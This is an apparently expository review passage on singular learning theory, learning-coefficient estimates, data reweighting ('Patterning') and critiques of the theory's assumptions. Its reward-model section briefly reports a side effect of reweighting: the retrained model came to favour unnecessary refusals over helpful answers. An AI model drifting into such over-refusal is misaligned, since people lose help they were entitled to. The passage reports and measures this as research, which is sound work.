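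In Pythia-14M, opening and closing brackets helped each other very early in training and interfered with each other later. Influence among tokens that complete a repeated sequence strengthened until about step 30,000 and then weakened. To examine this more closely, Lee and colleagues trained their own copy of the model and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. Influence between repeated sequences rose sharply as induction heads formed, but the standard induction score, which was designed for this mechanism, began to rise slightly earlier, so influence would not have given an earlier warning in this case.

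They also intervened in a transformer with 3 million parameters. In separate runs, they gave induction tokens four times their normal weight for 500 steps, starting at different points between steps 0 and 5,000. The earliest interventions delayed induction heads or prevented stable ones from forming. Starting at step 2,000 made little difference to the timing. Starting at step 4,000 or 5,000 made the heads form earlier than in the unmodified run, where they formed at around step 7,000.

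All the runs had the same starting weights and data order, so the differences must come from the intervention. But each window had only one run, so another random seed might give a different pattern. A simpler possible explanation is that induction heads depend on first-layer heads, so extra training before those have formed may only interfere with learning.

### Patterning: choosing data to produce a structure

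In *Patterning*, published in January 2026, Wang and Murfet (2026) used susceptibilities to calculate how to change the data to get a desired change in the measured quantities. If χ is a table of susceptibilities, a small change in the data, dh, changes the measured quantities by dμ = χ·dh, ignoring constant factors. The pseudo-inverse of χ then gives the smallest dh that should produce the desired dμ. For instance, if two examples have susceptibilities of 3 and 1 and the desired change is 1, the solution is to raise their weights by 0.3 and 0.1.

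Their first target was the induction circuit in the 3-million-parameter language model. The second principal component had already linked the circuit to a set of tokens, so they multiplied the weight of those tokens in the loss by 0, 1, 2 or 4 and trained four models for each setting. With a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With higher weights they formed earlier, and models with a weight of 4 often had three instead of one or two.

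This is an intervention, since the researchers changed the data and trained new models. But anyone who knows what induction heads do would expect a network to need training on repeated sequences to develop them, so what the susceptibilities contributed was a way to select the tokens.

The second experiment was a more ambitious attempt to choose between two algorithms with equal training loss. Small transformers had to decide whether a string of brackets was correctly nested. The training set left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not correctly nested. A network could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by comparing the two counts. Its answers on the excluded strings show which rule it learned.

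When two rules have equal loss, the free energy formula favours the one with the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet looked for training examples that would raise the LLC of one rule more than the other. They measured susceptibilities in 30 trained models and found two useful types of example. "Almost nested" strings are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end. "Almost equal" strings have two extra brackets of one kind, and for much of their length more brackets have closed than opened. Wang and Murfet generated more strings of each type and trained 100 models on each data set.

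| Training data | Intended effect on the LLC | Measured effect on the LLC estimate | Mean accuracy on excluded strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | none | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | raise it for nesting | rose for nesting, barely changed for counting | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" strings | raise it for counting | fell for both, most for nesting | 0.497 |

An accuracy near 1 means that a model checks nesting, and an accuracy near 0 means that it compares counts. Both data sets shifted the models in the intended direction, and with "almost nested" strings all 100 models learned to compare counts. But the second data set worked for a reason the researchers had not planned. They suggest that the change in the data was too large for a linear approximation. The difference between a susceptibility and the rate of change of the LLC could also have contributed.

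This comes close to directly manipulating degeneracy, which the 2024 study of developmental stages did not do. However, new examples change the gradients as well as the LLC. An "almost nested" string looks correct until its last two brackets, so training on it mainly rewards exact counting. In an "almost equal" string, closing brackets outnumber opening ones for much of its length, an error that a nesting rule detects. Ordinary gradient training on these examples might therefore produce the same result whatever happened to the LLC.

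Wang and Murfet set the new weights once, before training began. Adjusting the data during training, as the developmental picture suggests, remained a plan. The models were also very small, and the LLC measurements in the bracket task used transformers with three layers and four attention heads per layer.

### A larger model, with a different target

The first practical application came in September 2026, when *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) applied the method to a reward model with 9 billion parameters. A reward model scores a chatbot's answers, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot. Such models tend to give higher scores to long, heavily formatted answers, even when the answers are wrong. All three researchers were listed under an organisation called Resolution, whereas in January Wang and Murfet had listed Timaeus.

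The researchers measured how each of 74,508 training pairs affected the model's loss on RM-Bench, a test of reward models. The correct answer is the longer or more formatted one in the test's easy comparisons and the plainer one in its hard comparisons. The researchers reweighted the pairs to raise the loss on the easy comparisons and lower it on the hard ones, then trained the model again. The table gives average accuracy over five runs.

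| Comparisons | Original data | Reweighted data |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| Normal (same style) | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% |
| Overall | 66.9% | 66.4% |

The gap between easy and hard fell from 45 percentage points to 17, so the model relied much less on style, but it did not become more accurate overall. Accuracy fell by 1.4 points on a second benchmark, which the researchers had also consulted when choosing their settings. A simple reweighting by length performed much worse, so the susceptibilities carried information beyond length.

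A serious side effect was that accuracy fell from 96% to 52% on easy comparisons where the model should prefer a helpful answer to an unnecessary refusal. Wang and colleagues traced most of this drop to a small class of training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal, and confirmed this with an ablation. A more detailed target with 15 quantities raised overall accuracy by 1.7 points but lowered the score on the second benchmark by 4.3 points.

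The weights also worked without recalculation on models of 2 billion and 27 billion parameters from the same family, and partly on a model from another family. This suggests that the weights reflect something about the data as well as the model used to calculate them.

This experiment was larger than the earlier ones but focused less on internal structure. It targeted losses on a benchmark rather than a particular circuit or LLC. The method was also less exact than the theory. The formula gave a negative weight to about 5% of the pairs, so the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs, which they call a heuristic.

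Scale also makes the sampling harder to trust. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, November 2026) examined the usual SGLD method in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. With a standard pull toward the trained weights, the sampler moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. With a pull strong enough to preserve the predictions, the samples reflected only the pull. Susceptibilities rely on the same kind of sampler, so in large models they may not describe the immediate neighbourhood of the trained network. The reward model's improvement on hard comparisons was measured after retraining, so it does not depend on the sampler's accuracy, but the explanation of why the weights work does.

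## 2025 and 2026: do the results confirm singular learning theory?

Much of the program's work, like the reweighting of the reward model's data, proved useful before anyone had shown that the theory's assumptions hold. Murfet argued in 2024 that Timaeus's experiments were valuable mainly for confirming the theory's claims about how Bayesian learning proceeds. Dmitry Vaintrob, who had estimated learning coefficients for modular addition at the 2023 hackathon, disagrees in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. He admires the experiments but thinks they support a broader view of learning, in which Watanabe's theory is a special case.

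### Thermodynamics without singularities

In statistical physics, a system at temperature T is in a state of energy E with probability proportional to exp(−E/T). The posterior has the same form, with the loss as energy and nβ as the inverse temperature. *A correspondence between thermodynamics and inference* (2017) develops this analogy and defines a "learning capacity" that corresponds to heat capacity.

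Free energy, susceptibility and the LLC estimate make sense for any loss, singular or not. A researcher can therefore use the LLC estimate to sort attention heads without assuming that the loss has a singularity or that the volume law holds at the tolerances the sampler explores.

Vaintrob lists several results he considers very good, including Baker and colleagues' work on susceptibilities, the work on attention heads and his own hackathon estimates. He says none of them is properly a result of singular learning theory, because none depends on an expansion around a singularity. He would like researchers to use terms from physics to describe what they measure.

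Hoogland and colleagues already claim less than he objects to, since they say that only "an analogy to the singular learning process" guided how they divided training into stages. But Murfet told Filan that the theory is mainly about how different kinds of degeneracy trade off and why Bayesian learning might prefer one to another. By that standard, confirming the theory requires evidence about that preference, and showing that the estimate varies between components is not enough.

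### Too few examples, and no exact singularity

Vaintrob accepts the theorem that, for any fixed network and data distribution, the free energy formula becomes accurate once the number of examples, n, is large enough. His first objection is that "large enough" may mean exponential in some power of the number of parameters. Appealing to the theorem's correctness would then be "true but boring" for realistic models.

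This is a worst case, and he admits that approximations often work far sooner than that. In the 18-parameter autoencoder, for example, the posterior switched close to the predicted 600 examples. Murfet cited that result in 2023, when he said experiments would have to settle whether the infinite-data limit is relevant. But the autoencoder had more than 30 examples per parameter and exactly known coefficients, and no comparable test exists for the transformers.

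The second objection would apply even with unlimited data. The theorem concerns the exact population loss, but researchers usually reason about an idealised version. A network may approximate a polynomial with sigmoid units, use a discrete Fourier transform where the ideal solution has a continuous one, or round its numbers. Each of these changes the loss slightly, which is generally enough to turn a quartic direction into a quadratic one. Losses with a nontrivial singularity have measure zero among all possible losses. Symmetries built into the architecture, such as the rescaling of ReLU units, survive these changes, but Vaintrob considers their effect small compared with what the experiments measure.

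However, the losses of neural networks are not arbitrary functions, and some other degeneracy is also robust. In the autoencoder's 5-gon, the sixth output is switched off, so three parameters have no effect on the loss. A small change in the data would not switch that output back on. The objection is stronger for directions that are nearly flat than for directions the network does not use.

### A quartic direction with a small quadratic term

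Suppose the idealised loss is w⁴, which has a coefficient of 1/4, and the actual loss is w⁴ + 0.0001w². The quadratic term exceeds the quartic one only when |w| is below 0.01, where the loss is less than 0.00000002. The actual loss still has a true coefficient of 1/2, because the coefficient describes the limit of small tolerances. The table gives the estimate that a perfect sampler with no pull would return.

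| nβ | Estimate |
|---|---|
| 22 | 0.25 |
| 5,450 | 0.25 |
| 1 million | 0.27 |
| 100 million | 0.37 |
| 10 billion | 0.49 |

For a quadratic term c·w², the change happens around nβ = 1/c², which is 100 million here. With the original setting of nβ = n/log n, reaching that value takes about 2.1 billion examples, and reaching an estimate of 0.49 takes about 260 billion.

A defender of the program can say that 1/4 is the useful answer because the true coefficient, 1/2, describes a scale that does not matter in practice. At every tolerance an experiment could reach, this direction behaves like a quartic one, and the theory applied to w⁴ predicts the estimate correctly.

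Vaintrob can answer that the theorem, applied to the actual loss, gives 1/2. Getting 1/4 requires choosing the idealised loss w⁴ and showing that it is accurate over the relevant range of n, and the theorem guarantees neither step.

With many directions, there may be no single idealised loss to choose. For example, a model might have 600 directions of this kind, with values of c spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one millionth to 1. At a given nβ, directions with c well above 1/√(nβ) contribute about 1/2 to the estimate and the others about 1/4. The estimate is about 175 at nβ = 100, 200 at 10,000 and 225 at a million. It rises by about 25 for every hundredfold increase in nβ and approaches the true value of 300 only when nβ is around a trillion. Each estimate correctly describes the landscape at one tolerance, but none in this range equals the learning coefficient of either the actual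 loss or the purely quartic one. Vaintrob believes that real estimates behave more like this and, in the regimes people study, do not level off as the theory predicts.

The transformer estimates were certainly far from the small-tolerance limit. Hoogland and colleagues used nβ = m/log m, where m is the batch size, because the original setting forces the sampler to take smaller steps and run longer as n grows. For the language model, nβ was about 22. Its estimate rose by 26.4 during the first stage, so the average gap in loss between the sampled networks and the trained one grew by 1.2 nats, about half as much as the test loss fell in the same stage.

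### Modular addition in wide networks

Vaintrob gives two examples in which he thinks the theory fails even as a first approximation. The first is modular addition with squared error, for which he relies on a mean-field analysis. Mean-field theory treats a wide network as a large number of neurons, each responding only to the average behaviour of the others. Unlike some older theories of wide networks, it does not assume the weights stay close to their starting values.

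According to this analysis, each neuron's incoming weights behave, to first order, like a random draw from one fixed distribution. The weights don't have to be precise, because the errors average out across neurons. With 10,000 neurons, the random error in the average is a hundredth of the spread of a single neuron's contribution.

The leading term of the free energy is then compatible with a fixed number of degrees of freedom per neuron. It comes from the enormous number of ways to draw the neurons, not from a region around a singularity. Vaintrob says that experiments with a Langevin sampler confirm the predictions. In an idealised setting, the predictions hold as long as n is below some exponential function of the number of neurons. Widening the network would therefore increase the n at which Watanabe's formula begins to apply.

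He stresses that the leading term involves a numerical integral that need not be rational, whereas a learning coefficient always is. No experiment can detect that difference, since every measurement has some error. The spread of the neurons' weights is a better test, because the posterior lies in different places under the two accounts.

If each neuron contributes a fixed amount, the LLC estimate should also grow in proportion to the width. Cullen and colleagues found this growth, which their own formula also predicts, but the hackathon networks showed little of it. Those networks may have been outside the mean-field regime, but their result does not obviously favour Vaintrob's account.

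### Matrices without a gap

The second example is factorising a matrix M into a product of two trainable matrices, as in low-rank methods for adapting large models. The exact Bayesian answer is known and depends only on M's singular values, the factors by which M stretches space in its principal directions. If some singular values are exactly zero, the theory gives the correct free energy only when n is much larger than the inverse square of the smallest nonzero singular value.

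In trained networks, most of a weight matrix's singular values roughly follow a power law, with the ith largest proportional to i^(−α) and α around 0.3 to 0.5. To apply the theory, one would have to pick a cutoff and treat the values below it as zero and the rest as clearly nonzero.

With α = 0.4 and a largest value of 1, the 1,000th singular value is 0.0631 and the 1,001st is less than 0.1% smaller. Resolving the 1,000th requires n well above 250, but any such n resolves the 1,001st just as well, so no sample size makes the cutoff accurate. By the same rough criterion, the number of resolved values grows as n^1.25, from about 1,000 at n = 250 to about 5,600 at n = 1,000. Complexity therefore keeps increasing with the data instead of settling at a fixed coefficient. Vaintrob reports that the simplified model gives even the wrong power law for the free energy.

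He considers this example particularly damning, but it is less complete than the first. He leaves out the derivation and calls the step from a full network to a single matrix sketchy. He also admits that the singular values outside the power law might matter more than he assumes, or that factorising a matrix might be a poor model of Bayesian learning in general.

The example does show a limit of the best accuracy tests. Furman and Lau's linear networks had targets of random rank, so many singular values were exactly zero. Those tests show that the estimator works when the theory's condition holds, but Vaintrob's objection is about cases where the condition fails.

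### A simplified data distribution

Chen and Murfet (2025) come closest to a theoretical defence in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*. They ask why the estimator gives stable results at checkpoints that are probably not minima of the population loss. They did not write the paper as a reply to Vaintrob's critique, though they cite an earlier post of his on the importance of temperature.

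They put the probability of each continuation after each context in a matrix and decompose it into modes. Each mode links a set of contexts to a set of continuations, and the mode's singular value measures the strength of that link. In a large text collection, one mode links contexts such as "in response", "in order" and "were subjected" to the word "to". If a token y always follows x and never appears elsewhere, the pair forms a mode whose strength is the square root of x's frequency. A pair that makes up one in 10,000 cases has a strength of 0.01, and a pair that makes up one in a million has a strength of 0.001.

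Removing the weak modes gives what Chen and Murfet call the effective distribution. They prove that the LLC estimates for the true and effective distributions are close if the model is insensitive to the difference between them. Suppose that, everywhere the sampler goes, switching distributions changes the gradient of the loss by less than A and the loss itself by less than B. With a constant step size, and ignoring small terms from finite data, the two estimates differ by at most

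nβ·Q·A / (γ/(nβ) − M) + 2nβ·B.

Here γ is the strength of the pull, Q bounds the steepness of the loss, and M bounds how fast its gradient changes. For nβ = 10, γ = 300, Q = 10 and M = 20, the limit is 10A + 20B. If A is 0.05 and B is 0.025, the estimates differ by at most 1.

Raising β makes this limit looser, so the guarantee remains useful only if the model is insensitive to smaller differences. Chen and Murfet therefore describe the inverse temperature β as a resolution dial. At a low β, the estimate reflects only the strong patterns in the data, and as β rises it also reflects rarer ones.

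This supports part of Vaintrob's case, because the estimate no longer describes the geometry of the true loss. But a perturbation too weak to matter at the chosen temperature cannot change the estimate much, which answers another part. The term 0.0001w², for example, has no visible effect at nβ = 22. Vaintrob hopes that singularities might reappear in a smaller set of relevant variables after a process like renormalisation in physics, and Chen and Murfet compare their truncation to such methods. But Chen and Murfet do not show that the effective loss has an exact singularity, and if the strengths of the modes follow a power law, there is no natural place to truncate them.

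The theorem's conditions are also demanding. It requires nβ·M to be less than γ, so M must be below 30 with the settings used for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. Chen and Murfet found no published curvature figure for large transformers, but a trained image network with 270,000 parameters had a curvature of about 150. They note that halving nβ and doubling γ would raise the limit to the same order of magnitude as that figure.

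The guarantee applies only when the pull outweighs the loss even in the steepest directions. Under those settings, the estimator cannot recover the true coefficient of an ordinary regular model, a problem the paper does not discuss. In a quadratic direction with curvature M, the expected estimate is ½·nβM/(nβM + γ), which is below 1/4 when nβM is less than γ, although the correct value is 1/2. The sampler may well ignore weak patterns under more useful settings, but the theorem does not establish this.

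Chen and Murfet also defend the use of unusual temperatures, citing a theorem of Watanabe's that allows β to be any fixed multiple of 1/log n. But keeping nβ at 10 for data sets of every size makes that multiple shrink towards zero as n grows, so the theorem does not apply.

### SGD and the posterior

Vaintrob's objections concern Bayesian learning itself. Applying the theory to trained networks also requires some relation between the posterior and SGD. Murfet thought the difference between the two need not rule this out, because the estimates can describe a network however it was trained, and the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis requires only that a transition in training match a Bayesian one at some sample size. Neither point explains why SGD would tend to reach the regions where the posterior concentrates.

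In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) try to derive the relation between SGD and Bayesian sampling. Earlier researchers had modelled SGD as an approximate Bayesian sampler by assuming quadratic minima, which degenerate networks don't have. Hennick and De Baerdemacker instead treat the late stage of training as diffusion through a porous material, in which dead ends and narrow passages slow the movement.

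In ordinary diffusion, the distance from the starting point grows as the square root of time, so doubling it takes four times as long. Weights move more slowly late in training. If distance grows as t^(1/4), for example, doubling it takes 16 times as long. Hennick and De Baerdemacker use the LLC, λ, to describe how much low-loss volume is near a point, and the spectral dimension, dₛ, to describe how fast SGD spreads through that volume. A relation from the physics of porous media then implies that distance grows as t^(dₛ/2λ) near critical points.

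They conclude that SGD settles locally into a distribution proportional to exp(−L/D), where L is the loss, in units that set a friction constant to 1. The effective temperature D is

D = ξ^(2 − 2λ/dₛ),

where ξ is the length scale at which one describes the motion. Raising this distribution to a suitable power and multiplying by the prior gives the Bayesian posterior. SGD is therefore a tempered version of Bayesian learning, with a temperature that depends on how freely the weights can move in each region.

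If this is right, SGD can favour the same regions as the posterior but switch between them at a different sample size. In the earlier example with regions A and B, the posterior switches at about 1,040 examples. If the temperature were 2 everywhere, the switch would come at about 2,080.

The first prediction tested is that dₛ cannot exceed λ, and all six models in the main comparison satisfy it. For a language model with a million parameters, dₛ was 21.4 and λ was 32, and for ResNet18 they were 0.57 and 72. But Hennick and De Baerdemacker calculate dₛ by measuring the exponent of the weights' movement and multiplying it by 2λ, so the prediction is true whenever the exponent is at most 1/2, whatever the value of λ. The test confirms that the weights move no faster than in ordinary diffusion, but it provides no evidence about the learning coefficient. ResNet18's exponent was only 0.004, so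 its weights had almost stopped moving, and a thousandfold increase in time would add about 3% to the distance they had moved.

The second test directly compares the distribution of SGD solutions with the posterior. Hennick and De Baerdemacker trained many identical networks with SGD on a small artificial data set of two interlocking crescents, and used SGLD to approximate the posterior. They grouped the solutions into clusters and compared the share that each method placed in each cluster. SGD favoured one cluster more than the posterior did, and the solutions in that cluster tended to have low LLC estimates. After the tempering correction, the shares agreed almost perfectly, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.009.

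However, they chose ξ = 0.5 by checking which values made the theoretical distribution fit the observed SGD distribution, and ξ affects even the direction of the correction. If λ/dₛ rises from 1 to 1.5, D rises from 1 to 2 when ξ is 0.5, but falls from 1 to 0.5 when ξ is 2. Because adjusting ξ can change the prediction this much and there are only a few clusters, close agreement is weak evidence.

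The theory also assumes large batches and a steady state, and does not yet cover adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which developers commonly use to train language models. The steady-state formula applies where λ is roughly constant, which Hennick and De Baerdemacker say tends to be true away from phase transitions. The formula therefore does not describe the moves between regions that are developmental interpretability's main concern.

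Even a complete theory of SGD would not answer Vaintrob's objections about the lack of data and the lack of exact singularities. He is willing to grant that training is Bayesian learning, or a mild variant in which each update counts for more or less than usual.

### Measurements that would separate the readings

The most direct test is to vary the temperature and see whether the estimate changes. If a singular model describes the network at some scale, the estimate should stay level over several orders of magnitude of nβ. If the estimate drifts across the whole range, as in the example with 600 directions, no single coefficient describes the network. In April 2025, Chen and Murfet wrote that researchers had used β to tune the sampler but had not yet studied its effect well beyond that.

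The pull alone can make the estimate drift. With γ = 100, increasing nβ from 10 to 1,000 raises the expected estimate for the loss w² from 0.08 to 0.48, even though that loss has the same shape at every scale. Increasing γ in proportion to nβ removes this effect in quadratic directions, but not in quartic ones.

Researchers could also compare the usual estimate with the one based on the variance of the loss. For a perfect sampler with a fixed pull, the variance-based estimate equals the usual estimate minus the slope of the usual estimate against log(nβ), so the two agree only where the usual estimate doesn't change with nβ. For w⁴ + 0.0001w², both are 0.25 at nβ = 5,450, but at nβ = 100 million the usual estimate is 0.37 and the variance-based one is 0.33. In the example with 600 directions, the two differ by only about 5 out of 200, so a real comparison would need long chains and Cai's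 correction for minibatch noise.

A second test would vary sample size and width. Researchers could repeat the autoencoder experiment on larger models, keeping the number of examples per parameter fixed, and check whether the free energy formula still predicts when the posterior switches. They could also, as Vaintrob suggests, widen the modular addition network at a fixed n and examine individual neurons in the sampled networks. Mean-field theory predicts that the neurons' weights will look like independent draws from a broad distribution.

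Matrix factorisation would be the easiest place to start, because the exact Bayesian answer is available. One set of targets could have a clear gap between large singular values and exact zeros, and another could have singular values that follow a power law. Both sides expect the theory to succeed on the first set, and the second would show how quickly its predictions get worse without a gap.

The useful experiment for SGD would be to fix ξ on one data set and use it to predict the shares of solutions on another. Repeating this at several sample sizes would show whether the preferred region changes for SGD when it changes for the tempered posterior.
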